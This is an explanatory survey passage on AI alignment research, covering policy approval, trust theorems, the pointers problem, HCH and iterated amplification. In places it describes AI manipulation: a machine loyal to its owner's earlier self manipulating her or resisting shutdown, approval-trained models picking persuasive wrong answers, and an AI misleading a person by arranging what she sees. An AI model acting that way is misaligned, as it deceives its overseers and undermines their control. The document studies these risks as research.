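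She doesn't need to trust the machine much to want its ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $1, the prize is $1 million, and a random ticket wins one time in ten million. A random ticket returns 10 cents on average, so buying one loses 90 cents. If she thinks the machine is right even once in a thousand times when it is sure of the numbers, its ticket is worth $1,000. She should refuse only if she puts that chance below one in a million. The plan above needs far more trust because failure would do half as much harm as success would do good.

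An owner who wrongly places almost no trust in the machine still loses the prize under policy approval. Demski accepts this, arguing that people don't want a machine to act in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable. His defence is weaker when the owner's reason is a bad one, and using trusted beliefs doesn't guarantee that people trust the right sources.

Demski concedes this when he discusses a manager who can state her daily problems formally and has a program that solves them. If she trusts the program, the machine gives her the program's answers. If she expects the program to find plans that satisfy the formal statement but cause trouble elsewhere, the machine doesn't use it. He admits that she may easily be mistaken about which programs to trust. A good record may also mislead her, since thirty years of accurate forecasts of ordinary floods are weak evidence that a program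 will correctly forecast the first flood to rise above the embankment's footing.

### When one agent can endorse another

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to find conditions under which trust is justified. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, within a specified range of modifications. When people build a machine, the question is whether they would have reason to wish they had built it differently.

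Their theorems deal with a simpler case, in which an updateless agent considers rewriting itself. The first concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, in a fair environment, meaning one where a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. Both have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

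Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so no later decision is left to trust. They want theorems that satisfy what they call the Vingean Principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust another without predicting exactly what the other will do. People who want help from a machine that knows more than they do would have to trust it in this way.

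Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules out these traps by assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself only because it is assumed to think its own decisions are good.

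The third theorem does better. The agent knows the rule by which it will make a later decision, though it doesn't know what the decision will be, and the theorem shows that it has no reason to override that decision in advance. This requires several further assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't force another self-modification.
- Forcing a later action has the same expected utility as behaving identically now and taking that later action anyway.
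- The agent expects its later choice to fit well with the best choice it can make now.
- The agent expects the later choice to be worth at least as much as if it could pick both actions together now.

Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

All three theorems assume that expected utility is calculated with one prior and one utility function, so they don't show that a human should trust a machine whose beliefs differ from hers. A policy-approval machine that had estimated her prior correctly would be closer to the case the theorems cover than a value learner, because it would judge its options by her probabilities. She would still need a reason to think its estimate was correct. Demski and colleagues describe the results as preliminary sketches, far from practical advice.

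### Caring about things in one's own model

Trusting a machine's forecasts is straightforward when the person and the machine agree about what the forecast concerns. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why they may not. People value trees, friends and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world. A latent variable is something a model includes to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. People also want these things to be real. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy isn't satisfied if the stranger only looks happy.

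Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. A genocide is taking place in one of those worlds, but it appears in hardly any of the pictures, so she doesn't rank that world lower because of it. The AI may conclude that she dislikes news of mass graves rather than genocide itself. It should aim at what she actually values, but those values are defined in terms of her model of the world. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses her model, but a better model may not contain the things she values. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, the latent variables in her model refer to.

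Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. The single-cause model is simpler because linking five symptoms to a hidden cause takes five connections, while linking each symptom to all the others takes ten. Suppose people who can only think in terms of the hidden condition ask an AI to eliminate depression, and the AI understands the ten connections but has no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't merely convince them that depression has gone, but if it adopts their model, it will treat depression badly.

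Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best of several bad ones. He suggests starting from what the people being helped believe about the AI. They can watch what it does, examine its design and judge whether its estimates of depression track actual depression. The AI should then pursue their values using models that people believe track what they care about. This is different from making its estimates agree with theirs, which it could do by fooling them.

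People can believe that someone else tracks something better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and whose prize-winning theory of depression has led to better treatments. You might trust her judgement of how depressed someone is over your own, even if you couldn't follow her theory. But the standard for better tracking still comes from you. Demski thinks it has to, because there may be no objective fact about a latent variable that could settle who tracks it better.

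Wentworth agrees that some version of this approach is needed but is more hopeful about translation. He thinks a general method for matching two models probably exists, and that it could return an error when a concept such as "ghost" has no match. Demski also points out that policy approval may not require a full solution to the problem, because people can expect a policy to turn out well without being convinced that the machine tracks every variable they care about.

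### How a machine could outperform the person whose prior it uses

In a review of Wentworth's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy says it overlooks that people learn. She argues that a person's model of the world is better understood as a prior over many possible models. Kosoy proposes a mathematical framework in which the person's values apply to a basic description of the world that leaves much of how the world works unspecified. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed account, with a rule that matches its states to those in the basic description.

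In the depression example, one hypothesis includes a hidden illness, and another includes symptoms that reinforce one another. Each has a rule for which of its states count as "depressed", so the person can move from the first to the second by ordinary updating without losing track of what she values. The basic description never changes, so the framework is a better fit for people who revise their theories of depression than for people who stop thinking "depression" means anything.

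Kosoy agrees with Demski that the machine should use the person's prior as well as her utility function, so that running it is rational from her point of view. But to infer both from what she does, the designer has to assume that she acts nearly optimally given them. A machine with the same prior and utility function would then seem to have almost no room to do better than she does.

Kosoy's answer is that the machine can observe and do things that the person can't. The buried sensor at the reservoir, which only the machine can read, is a simple case. Kosoy treats extra computing power in a similar way. Running a program counts as an action and its output as an observation, so a machine with a fast computer has, in effect, a sensor that the engineer lacks. The extra computing power also lets the machine consider a richer set of hypotheses than the engineer could alone.

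The answer works to the extent that the engineer has reasonable beliefs about what the outputs mean. If she gives no weight to flood simulations, a machine that uses her prior gains nothing by running one. Kosoy also leaves open what such a machine is guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on how well the person's values are satisfied.

### The prior that people would endorse

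Demski's version of Wentworth's ghost example illustrates why trusted sources may not be enough. In it, almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. Learning that there are no ghosts needn't be a problem if their beliefs already determine how they would respond, but it becomes one if they don't trust that response. They might keep the old values without the explanation, discard everything they had justified through ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. A reliable source can tell them that ghosts don't exist, but they would need help with the philosophy to decide how to change. One reader doubted that many people's values depend so heavily on a single belief.

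Demski proposes aiming for the endorsed prior, the one that humans would accept on reflection. He first considers an ideally rational person. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, it can make plans she has good reason to distrust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that uses her prior will trust it too, so she loses nothing by having it use her prior. He concludes that learning the prior is as much a part of alignment as learning values.

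For real people, he applies the argument to the prior they endorse rather than the one they actually have. The AI should learn how people think they ought to revise their ideas when something like ghosts turns out not to exist, which may differ from how they usually revise them.

This is part of a wider programme. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes that machines learn normativity, meaning correct behaviour in roughly the sense of "should". He describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, so they needn't come from maximising any set of values. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the problem that designers have no perfect loss function, the numerical score that training tries to minimise. In his essay on pointers, Demski responds by treating all human feedback as imperfect evidence of what people mean, and by letting people give feedback on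 how the machine thinks as well as on what it does.

The endorsed prior is harder to find than an actual one, because nobody has yet done the reflection it depends on. It also can't just be what people would believe after learning everything relevant. In the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the human wants the machine to pay because her prior leaves the digit uncertain. If reflection included looking the digit up, the endorsed prior would already include its value and the machine would refuse. So reflection has to improve how she reasons about the digit while leaving her uncertain of its value.

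In his comments on *Policy Alignment*, Wei Dai says he is so unsure what his own prior should be that he doubts it contains anything he would want an AI to adopt uncritically. He thinks whether an AI should use his prior depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each possible world, he might want the AI to use his own prior, since it would then be part of his values.

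Demski replies that someone who is this unsure expects to change his mind when he meets good philosophical arguments. A machine that plans by that person's present prior will therefore act differently when such arguments turn up, and it may devote a lot of computing power to looking for them. Demski is less confident about beliefs that change through thinking alone. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent hasn't had time to prove or refute, improves those probabilities as it runs. Demski doubts that its beliefs at any particular moment, or a human's, deserve to be fixed forever.

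*Understanding Trust* suggests how a bad starting point might do less harm. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Omega then asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to learn from them and pay only if the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11, so an updateless agent updates in the ordinary way. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the practice tosses shouldn't affect the decision. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat the results of their own reasoning as this agent treats the practice tosses, but they haven't yet worked out how.

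Shah's remaining worry is that a policy-approval machine could manipulate the human beliefs it is aligned to. He suggests that the machine might outperform people by explaining its plans to them, so that they approve of things they would otherwise have rejected. But an explanation also changes the beliefs the machine uses to judge its plan.

Using her beliefs from before the explanation gives some protection against being talked into bad plans. In the earlier example, a plan is worth +100 if good and −50 if bad, and her prior that it is good is 0.1. Suppose the machine's policy is to explain the plan and carry it out if she agrees. If she expects to be convinced by 95 per cent of good plans and 5 per cent of bad ones, the policy is worth 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 7.25. If she thinks the machine could also talk her into 95 per cent of bad plans, the policy is worth 9.5 − 42.75 =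 −33.25, and the machine doesn't follow it. The protection fails if she underestimates how easily the machine could persuade her.

Fixing her beliefs at the start also carries a risk. Demski notes that a machine loyal to the person as she was when she switched it on might manipulate her later self, or stop her from shutting it down, if her earlier self would have endorsed that. A machine that always serves her current self avoids this, but its aims are as inconsistent over time as hers. An endorsed prior would let her beliefs improve without leaving them open to manipulation, if someone can specify which changes of mind count as reflection. HCH is one attempt to specify this, and Christiano has also proposed a method for fitting a human prior to data.

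## HCH: a human who can consult copies of the same human

In HCH, a person reflects by consulting copies of herself. Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he first posted in January 2016. He imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. It answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano wrote that he knew no better way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought HCH had plenty of problems.

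If H(q, M) stands for the answer Hugh gives to a question q when he can consult M, the definition is a single equation:

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

### The tree of consultations

HCH appears on both sides of the equation. Repeatedly replacing the HCH on the right with its definition produces a tree, with the person who receives the original question at the top, the copies she consults below her, and the copies they consult below them.

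Suppose the engineer at the reservoir has to decide whether to open the gates. She consults two copies of herself, A and B, and each of them consults two more.

| Person | Question she receives | Answers she gets from her copies | Answer she returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Should we open the gates fully tonight? | 0.3 from A, 0.1 from B | Yes |
| A | If we open the gates fully, how likely is the embankment to break? | "A metre" from A1, "3 in 10" from A2 | 0.3 |
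| A1 | With the gates fully open, how far above the embankment's footing will the water rise? | None | A metre |
| A2 | How often do embankments like ours break when the water is a metre above the footing? | None | 3 in 10 |
| B | If we keep the gates shut, how likely is the dam to fail? | 0.5 from B1, 0.2 from B2 | 0.1 |
| B1 | With the gates shut, how likely is the water to top the dam? | None | 0.5 |
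| B2 | If the water tops the dam, how likely is the dam to fail? | None | 0.2 |

B multiplies 0.5 by 0.2 to get 0.1. The engineer thinks a dam failure would be ten times as bad as a broken embankment, so she compares 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the embankment with 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the dam, and opens the gates. If she had decided alone, she would have thought mainly about the embankment and kept the gates shut.

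Each copy sees only the question she receives and the answers to her own questions. A2 looks through the office's flood records without knowing that anyone is about to make a decision. The engineer gets the number 0.3 without learning that it is based on ten old cases, unless A mentions this or the engineer asks. Each question has to make sense on its own, so A has to tell A1 that the gates will be open.

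This tree contains seven people. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions and the tree goes three levels below the top, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions each and one day of thinking per person. That tree would have 1,111,111,111 people, counting the top person as the first level, and would do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers to other material, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would spend their days doing.

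### What the definition leaves open

The equation determines answers only once someone specifies who H is and what conditions she works under. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* specifies most of these details for a very similar process. The human is Christiano himself, and he has a few days to answer each question. He can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends as well as consult the machine. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. His surroundings are the same each time, so it is always "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question.

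The choice of person matters because extra copies don't help someone who can't use them. Christiano says a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. He hopes a sensible adult with a few days is past some threshold, because she knows to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and has time to use the answers. He thinks the difference is clear in chess, where a four-year-old with this kind of help would still play terribly and an adult would probably play perfectly.

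The limit on messages determines how much of a copy's findings can reach the person above. Rafael Harth's comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* treats HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and thinking time, each with an infinite tree. But an infinite tree may not determine a single answer.

### Several solutions to one equation

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano writes the equation as J = R[J]. Here J is a rule for answering every question, and R[J] is the rule he would end up following if he could consult J. A rule that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point, because consulting it and thinking further leaves it unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if answers can be random. For example, suppose Hugh always contradicts the machine on a yes-or-no question. Neither a definite "yes" nor a definite "no" satisfies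 the equation. But if the machine says "yes" with probability p, Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is 1/2.

There may also be many fixed points. If Hugh passes the question straight to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer satisfies the equation. Christiano shows how this could happen by accident in chess. To find out whether White can win, Hugh asks the machine about the position after each possible move, and each copy does the same until the game is over. This works unless positions repeat. If White wins from position X exactly when White wins from position Y, then "White wins from both" and "White wins from neither" are both consistent, although the correct result may be a draw.

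Some fixed points could be harmful. Christiano imagines a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are considering. The reader who asked about ten levels also worried about an answer that brainwashes people into repeating it, or a tree of humans convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. Christiano replied that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends. If one of them is bad, he wrote, designers have to work to rule it out and shouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

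In the earlier essay, he doubts that a virus could take over completely, because he can answer some questions directly and wouldn't respond to those with a virus. That argument doesn't rule out a virus that affects only the questions he finds hard. He also describes a risky way to search for a good plan, in which Hugh finds the best plan he can, asks the machine "What is the best plan?", and switches if its answer looks better. Hugh will then keep returning a plan that looks better than every alternative, even if it is merely persuasive.

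A limit on depth removes the ambiguity. We can define a series of trees, each one level deeper than the last:

HCH₀(q) = H(q, nothing)

HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁)

The people at the bottom have nobody to consult, so their answers depend only on the question and on who they are. Those answers determine what the people one level up say, and so on to the top. Each question therefore has one answer, or one probability distribution over answers if people behave randomly. People can still pass a harmful answer up the tree, but someone in the tree has to come up with it first.

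A shrinking budget has the same effect. Suppose a question comes with a budget of 100 hours, and the person who receives it must spend at least one hour and divide the rest among the questions she asks. No chain can then be longer than 100 people, but the tree can go deeper on hard parts of the problem than on easy ones. In the chess example, each question could state how many moves are left before the game counts as a draw. Christiano calls questions "well-founded" when they are arranged so that every chain ends.

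These limits make the definition precise, but they don't ensure good answers. If every copy of Hugh passes the question down unchanged, the answer at the top is just what Hugh would have said alone. The answers may also depend on the depth of the tree. If Hugh always contradicts the machine, the top answer alternates between "yes" and "no" with each added level, however deep the tree goes. Anyone who treats HCH as a person's considered view therefore needs a reason to expect the answers to stop changing as the tree gets deeper, or a reason to prefer a particular depth.

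### Variants of HCH

Nobody can run billions of perfect copies of a person, so Christiano also defines versions of HCH that replace perfect imitation with something a real system could do.

HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, P. Its output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ itself. This differs from P's prediction of the ideal HCH, and Christiano expects it to be less accurate. But designers can check P's prediction against the answer a real person writes after consulting P, whereas nobody can observe what the ideal HCH would have said.

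In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm, A, looks for the output that a human would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. A person can often recognise a good answer that she couldn't have produced, so A has more room to do better than her. In another version of *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano distinguishes max-HCHᴬ from having A maximise the score that the ideal HCH would give. He thinks that maximising HCH's score would be much more likely to produce good actions, but ordinary training can't achieve this because nobody can supply the scores. Another variant, HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, uses a market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

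None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learning algorithm or market it uses. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCHᴬ can probably match the algorithm's abilities but the other two probably can't. He also sees a conflict between ability and safety, because a more guarded human accepts less help but is more likely to keep the results in line with her interests.

Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, calls the original definition of HCH "weak HCH". In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu says most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

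The difference matters when a task requires knowledge that the human doesn't have. Zhu considers someone who knows no calculus and has to design a rocket. In weak HCH, whatever one copy works out about calculus has to fit into her answer, and other branches of the tree may have to work it out again. In strong HCH, the copies can build up a shared textbook, and each copy can add to it or use a small part of it without understanding the whole. Zhu compares the copies to ants in a colony, and says he is still somewhat confused about the details.

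### An ideal, a scheme and a model of computation

*Epistemology of HCH* argues that researchers ask very different questions about HCH because they use the name for different things. The essay first rejects the idea that HCH explains something we can observe, the way a theory of lightning does. There are no examples of fully enlightened judgement to check HCH against.

The essay instead suggests reading HCH as a definition of enlightened judgement, which we can test against our intuitions. For example, an enlightened judgement should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. The essay borrows a standard from Vanessa Kosoy, who prefers philosophical theories that are simple and fit our intuitions where those intuitions are reliable. It also gives a possible counterexample, based on an argument by Joe Collman. If the human in HCH cares about the world, she may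 think a question about a film review is a wasted opportunity and return a cure for cancer instead. The cure would be very useful, but we would hardly call it an enlightened answer to the question.

HCH can also be treated as an alignment scheme that someone could try to build. We then assume that its answers are the ones we want and ask how closely a real system could approximate them and what that would require. *Epistemology of HCH* calls the scheme "intermediary" because HCH describes a structure to aim for but not how to train a machine to have it.

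Finally, we can treat HCH as a model of computation, an abstract computer that works by asking and answering questions. But describing the human as "reasonable" or "cooperative" in mathematical terms may be as hard as defining good judgement, so theorists replace her with something simpler. Demski, for instance, treats HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs would do if they could consult the same device.

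Demski used this to compare HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved claims. A logical inductor's beliefs are guaranteed to become coherent in certain ways, and he sees no reason to expect the same of HCH by default. He suggests that HCH might achieve this coherence if the human's deliberation eventually noticed and corrected every Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. This matters to anyone who hopes to take probabilities from HCH, because a tree of careful people could still give contradictory answers.

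### What the tree could compute

The most precise results about HCH come from treating it as a model of computation. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory solving them takes as the input gets longer. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger applies these classes to methods for training AI. He extends other researchers' analysis of debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

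Hubinger makes some strong assumptions. The human can reliably solve any problem in the class P, which covers problems that take a reasonable number of steps, and nothing harder. Models can be arbitrarily powerful, and the human can consult them instantly. A method then "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the human has some strategy that makes a perfectly trained model give the right answer. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), updates the results, some of which come from other researchers:

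| Method | Class it can access | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the human alone | P | Solvable in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponentially many steps |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those where exponentially many steps are enough to check a proof that the answer is "yes" |
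| Strong HCH | R | Solvable by some program that always finishes |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The results are lower bounds, so a method may be able to do more than the table shows.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH could access PSPACE, using a trick that also appears in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Each question contains a complete snapshot of a computation. Each person advances the computation by one step and asks a copy what the new snapshot eventually leads to. When the computation finishes, the result passes back up the chain. The snapshot must be small enough to fit in a question.

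An exponentially long computation may use too much memory for that. In the proof for EXP, people instead ask about tiny parts of the computation, such as which symbol is in memory cell 4,000,000 at step 9,000,000. The answer depends only on a few facts about the previous step, and each person asks copies for those facts. The questions stay short even when the numbers in them are huge, because seven digits are enough to pick out any of ten million steps.

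The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the computation. If each answer needs three answers about the previous step, a computation of only 1,000 steps takes more than 10^477 people. The definition of HCH ignores the resources this would require.

Strong HCH can compute more because its messages may contain pointers, which are references to text stored elsewhere. A person can follow a pointer to the one symbol she needs, change it and pass the pointer on, even if the whole text is too long for her to read. Copies working this way can carry out any computation that eventually finishes.

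We can learn little from these proofs about how well real people would do. Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that multiplying a trillion numbers is in P but no human can do it, and that people can solve small examples of problems thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with the size of the input, but a person's limits stay fixed. The proofs also assume that nobody makes mistakes. If each person in a 1,000-step chain is right 99.9 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 37 per cent of the time.

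The strategies also start from a program that solves the problem, which the human runs one step at a time. The engineer has no such program for deciding whether to flood the lower streets. The results show that short, simple contributions can add up to very long calculations, which is encouraging when someone already knows what to calculate. They don't show whether people can break a question about ethics, or about what evidence means, into such contributions.

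One reader also objected that physical machines probably can't solve the hardest problems in these classes at any useful scale, so no real model could be trained as perfectly as the proofs assume. Arguments that HCH would be safe under perfect training therefore don't establish that a real trained model would be safe. Hubinger broadly accepts this, but thinks it means researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfectly trained models. He regards the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory.

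### Long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition

An obvious alternative to HCH is to ask what one person would conclude after thinking for an arbitrarily long time. Zhu describes HCH as an attempt to capture this, since one copy can make some progress on a problem and hand it to the next. If that works, he argues, a weak HCH could do the thinking of a whole economy, because it could imitate one person working for years, then teams of such people, then teams of teams.

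But each person in HCH thinks for an hour or a few days, not years, and only what she writes down survives. This works well enough when a job divides easily. To search a century of daily gauge readings for warning signs, the engineer can give each of about 36,500 copies one day's readings. The time limit is more of a problem when someone has to absorb a subject before she can see what to ask, as the reader who worried about calculus pointed out.

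Zhu uses Fermat's last theorem to try to show how much patience could achieve. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to match one year of that person's progress. He assumes the same ratio between IQs of 160 and 140, and between 140 and 120. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The conclusion depends on these ratios, for which Zhu offers no evidence. The argument also concerns a reasoner who builds on her own earlier work, so it applies to HCH only if the copies can pass on what they have learned.

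One advantage of starting afresh is that each copy in HCH begins as the person whose judgement we wanted, and her values don't have centuries to drift. After 10,000 years, a person might have changed so much that her present self would no longer trust her. The answers a copy reads may still mislead her, though.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not specify how the thinking happens. *Epistemology of HCH* describes it as what someone would want if she had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and understood her own mind well enough to catch its biases. CEV is therefore well-informed and unbiased by definition, whereas supporters of HCH, which is defined as a procedure, have to argue that the procedure leads to answers with those qualities. But designers can try to approximate HCH's structure, while CEV includes no instructions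 for building anything.

A person with all the facts knows how much Mars weighs, but HCH can give an exact figure only if the copies have enough information to work it out or can collect it in the time available. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano argues that this limit may not matter when a machine uses HCH to decide what to do, because a sensible answer may be to run an experiment. The machine would have to run the experiment under any definition, since it doesn't already have the result.

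A deep tree could, however, work out facts that anyone can calculate, such as the digit of pi in the counterfactual mugging. The machine will pay only if its prior leaves that digit uncertain, so designers couldn't just use the tree's present probabilities as the prior. They would have to ask the tree which prior the machine should use, and rely on the people in it to see that the digit should stay uncertain.

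## Iterated distillation and amplification: training a model toward HCH

Even a shallow HCH tree needs far more people than anyone could hire. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) aims to train a model that answers as the tree would, using only one person at a time with a few assistants. The name comes from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme. In the amplification step, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to copies of the current model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers quickly and without the person. That model then assists the person in the next round.

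### The training loop

With H for the person and M for the model, the method is:

```
M₀ ← Distill(H alone)
for n = 1, 2, 3, …:
    Mₙ ← Distill(H assisted by copies of Mₙ₋₁)
```

At the reservoir, the engineer first answers simple questions alone, such as how often embankments break when the water is a metre above the footing. M₀ learns to answer these as she does. In round 1, she is asked how likely the embankment is to break if the gates open fully. She puts two simple questions to copies of M₀ and combines their answers, and M₁ learns to give the combined answer directly. In round 2, she must decide whether to open the gates, so she asks one copy of M₁ about the embankment and another about the dam. M₂ learns to make this decision in one step, while HCH would need seven people to make it.

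Suppose every distillation is perfect, so that each model answers every question exactly as its teacher would. Then M₀(q) is H(q, nothing), which is HCH₀(q) by definition. If Mₙ₋₁ matches HCHₙ₋₁, the assisted person's answer is H(q, HCHₙ₋₁), which is HCHₙ(q), and Mₙ learns to give that answer. By induction, n rounds of amplification reproduce a tree with n levels of copies below the top. If the person asks ten questions each time, the model after three rounds answers as a tree of 1,111 copies would, although the person never consults more than ten assistants for any one answer.

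Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a working version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They start with a model that answers at random, which is equivalent to starting with the person alone because the model gives no useful help. They also train one model continuously instead of a series of separate ones. As the model improves, so does the team it belongs to, so the target the model is trained toward keeps changing.

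To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers. It then produces most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues expect learning to do this to take far fewer human examples than learning the whole task, since splitting up a question is easier than answering it unaided. But the second model needs constant retraining, because the answers it combines keep changing.

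The training questions have to include the smaller questions as well as the ones people care about. Otherwise the person would be relying on assistants for kinds of question the assistants had never been trained on. The finished model doesn't keep the tree, and may reach its answers in a completely different way. That can make it much more efficient, but nobody can check an answer by reading through the steps that led to it.

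The loop makes progress only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. In their example of comparing two transit system designs, copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly, and the person would decide how much each of these matters. By learning from her decisions, the model would learn her value judgements along with the facts.

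### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) points out that AlphaGo Zero, a successful program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, already used a loop of this kind. The program learned one function that suggests moves and another that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it ran 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations, guided by both functions. Training then adjusted the first function to predict the move the search had chosen. This made the next search stronger, which gave the function a better target. The search is a form of amplification, and learning to predict its result is a form of distillation.

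Christiano finds this encouraging because most reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. A loop like AlphaGo Zero's needs a way to improve a policy, and it converges on a policy that the improvement step no longer changes. If designers could find an improvement step that kept the policy aligned, they could repeat it to get a powerful, aligned system. Christiano doesn't think searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would keep the policy aligned, but he thinks letting the system "think longer" might.

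The comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails because Go has an outside measure of success. As one reader of the essay observed, "eventually someone actually wins the game", even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always has a real result to learn from. Christiano agreed that it is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general. In IDA, the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits up questions and combines the answers. If the engineer always counts the same risk twice, the model learns to do so too, and there is no outside result to expose the mistake. OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one up.

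Go also makes ability and alignment hard to tell apart. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single scale. A program that plays better is also doing more of what its designers wanted. A reservoir model that gets better at predicting floods, however, may not serve the town any better. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that such a loop can build ability, but it provides little evidence about whether the loop would preserve a system's aims.

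### Imitation, approval and debate

The loop can use different training signals, which require different work from the person. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the version described so far imitative amplification. The person writes an answer with the current model's help, and training brings the model's own answer closer to hers. Perfect training would lead to HCH, but only with unlimited data, model capacity and time. Hubinger sees this as an advantage because HCH consists entirely of people, whom designers can choose and instruct.

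In approval-based amplification, the model proposes an answer, the person rates it with the help of her assistants, and training pushes the model toward higher ratings. Judging answers is usually easier than producing them, so Hubinger thinks this method could speed up training and lead to ideas no human would have had.

Perfect training on approval generally leads not to HCH but to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model gives whatever answer would earn the highest rating from the person below it, who consults an older model. The models are therefore searching again for answers that merely look good. Suppose the model can choose among a million answers to one of the engineer's questions. She would give the best honest answer 9 out of 10 and almost every wrong answer less than 5, but ten wrong answers are so persuasive that she would give them 10. She misjudges only one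 answer in 100,000, yet a model that maximises her rating gives one of those ten every time, whereas a model that imitates her does so only if she would have written it herself. Her assistants might warn her, but they have also learned to give answers that earn high ratings.

In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview about training on human feedback, Emmons defines this kind of failure as one where the human overestimates how well things went, and her estimate is higher than it would have been if the AI had followed the best policy. By this definition, an AI can mislead someone without making a false statement, just by arranging what she sees.

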